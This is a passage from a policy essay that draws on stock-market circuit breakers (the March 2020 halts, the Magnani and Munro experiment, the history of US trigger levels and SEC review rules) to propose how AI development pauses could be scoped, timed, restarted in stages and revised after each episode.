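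Even a well-rehearsed halt can let some trades through. In March 2020, all of the more than 9,000 US stocks and funds stopped trading in time, but about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel them. These figures come from the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the present US rule permanent.

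Coordination is less common elsewhere. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which only six of 15 exchange operators that ran both a share market and a derivatives market coordinated halts between the two. Critics of coordination argue that each market needs limits suited to its own products, and that reopening several markets together is technically difficult.

Trading halts in European shares often work without formal coordination between venues, because investors on smaller venues wait for the main exchange's price. An AI developer has no such reason to wait, since it gains ground by working while the leader is paused. Broad coverage therefore matters more for an AI pause than for a halt in one European share, and the case for it is among the firmest lessons here.

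Broad coverage means covering a range of activities as well as companies. If a rule stops training but lets a company use its best unreleased model for research, much of the work can continue. If it stops only public releases, all training can continue. Different triggers for the same danger would also repeat the futures problem, because one group of developers would stop while another carried on. This is a reason to use the common thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose.

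### How long the stop lasts and how it ends

*Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) tested whether a halt helps by giving people time to learn. Eighty students played 55 rounds of a selling game in groups of four. Each player started a round with one asset, and the round ended at a random moment. In half the rounds, anyone still holding the asset at the end received 20 points. In the other half, the remaining players had to sell. The first player to sell got 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2, which gave players a reason to sell before the others.

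Every four seconds the players saw a hint about how the round would end. In some sessions the hints were right 67.5% of the time, and in others only 53%. Some sessions also had a circuit breaker, which stopped all selling for ten seconds if two players tried to sell within three seconds of each other.

When the hints were good, the breaker raised the players' earnings by 6.7 percentage points, measured as a share of the most they could have earned. When the hints were poor, it lowered earnings by 5.6 points and brought the first sale forward by about three seconds, a small magnet effect. In the second half of the game, the loss shrank to about 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the gain persisted.

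A halt lasted long enough for about two hints. If both pointed to a forced sale, a player who had put the chance of one at 50% should have raised that estimate to 81% when hints were reliable, but only to 56% when they were unreliable. With unreliable hints, players lost time to the halt and learned almost nothing.

The way Magnani and Munro measured losses favors halts. They counted an early sale as a loss only in rounds that ended well, so their measure misses the harm when a halt stops someone from making a necessary sale. They point out that bad news can build up during a halt. In one round, more bad hints arrived while selling was suspended, and two players rushed to sell as soon as it resumed.

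For an AI pause, the corresponding question is what people will learn or build during it. A pause would let slow laboratory trials, like Anthropic's in biology, catch up with the models, but only if it lasted at least as long as the trials. If a trial takes six months, a three-month pause ends with the same uncertainty and still gives developers a reason to hurry before it starts.

US exchanges have similarly matched the length of halts to the time the work takes. In 1996 they halved the original one- and two-hour halts because they and the brokers had become faster at handling large imbalances between buyers and sellers. They cut the halts to 15 minutes in 2012.

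A regulator could set the minimum length of an AI pause by the slowest task that has to be finished, such as a trial or a security upgrade. It could extend the pause if the task was not complete, publishing its reason each time. Some exchanges already extend their reopening auctions in a similar way. The MWCB Working Group reported that in March 2020, funds on those exchanges were less likely to need another pause soon after reopening than funds on Nasdaq, which did not extend its auctions. The funds also differed in other ways, so the extensions may not fully explain the result. Nasdaq has since adopted the practice.

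The restart can also happen in stages. Since October 2020, index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so the stock market has a price to work from. After an AI pause, developers might first run the new model only in secure tests, then use it for research, and finally release it. The first stage would show whether the safeguards work before much depends on them.

### Revising the rule after each episode

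No exchange got its first design right, and the US trigger has moved in both directions.

| Year | First US trigger | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points, then about 12% | The crash of 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4% | Rising share prices had shrunk the old limit to about 4.5% |
| 1998 | 10% | The market had halted after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 2012 | 7% | The flash crash had not triggered a halt |

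After the halts of March 2020, the exchanges kept the 7% trigger and asked to make the rule permanent. The SEC at first objected that the proposal included no way to keep assessing whether the design was still suitable, and the New York exchange amended it. The exchanges must now report to the SEC within six months of any market-wide halt, review the rule whenever the market falls 5%, and take part in regular tests. The 5% condition is especially useful because it makes them study near-misses as well as halts.

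The exchanges' MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading for comparison, and volatility normally falls after the opening anyway.

Parts of such a system exist for AI, including Anthropic's risk reports, METR's reviews of them, and California's requirement that developers publish their reasons for any change. But a company can still revise the threshold that would stop it, and no regulator has to approve the revision.

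The closest equivalent of the 5% review would be a review whenever a result fell within the test's margin of error of a threshold. One such result was the estimated 1.97-fold acceleration at Anthropic, where the threshold was 2. The developer would have a fixed time to publish what it measured, what it did and whether the threshold should move, and an outside body could reject any change to the threshold. In markets, the review requirement came from this power to reject changes.
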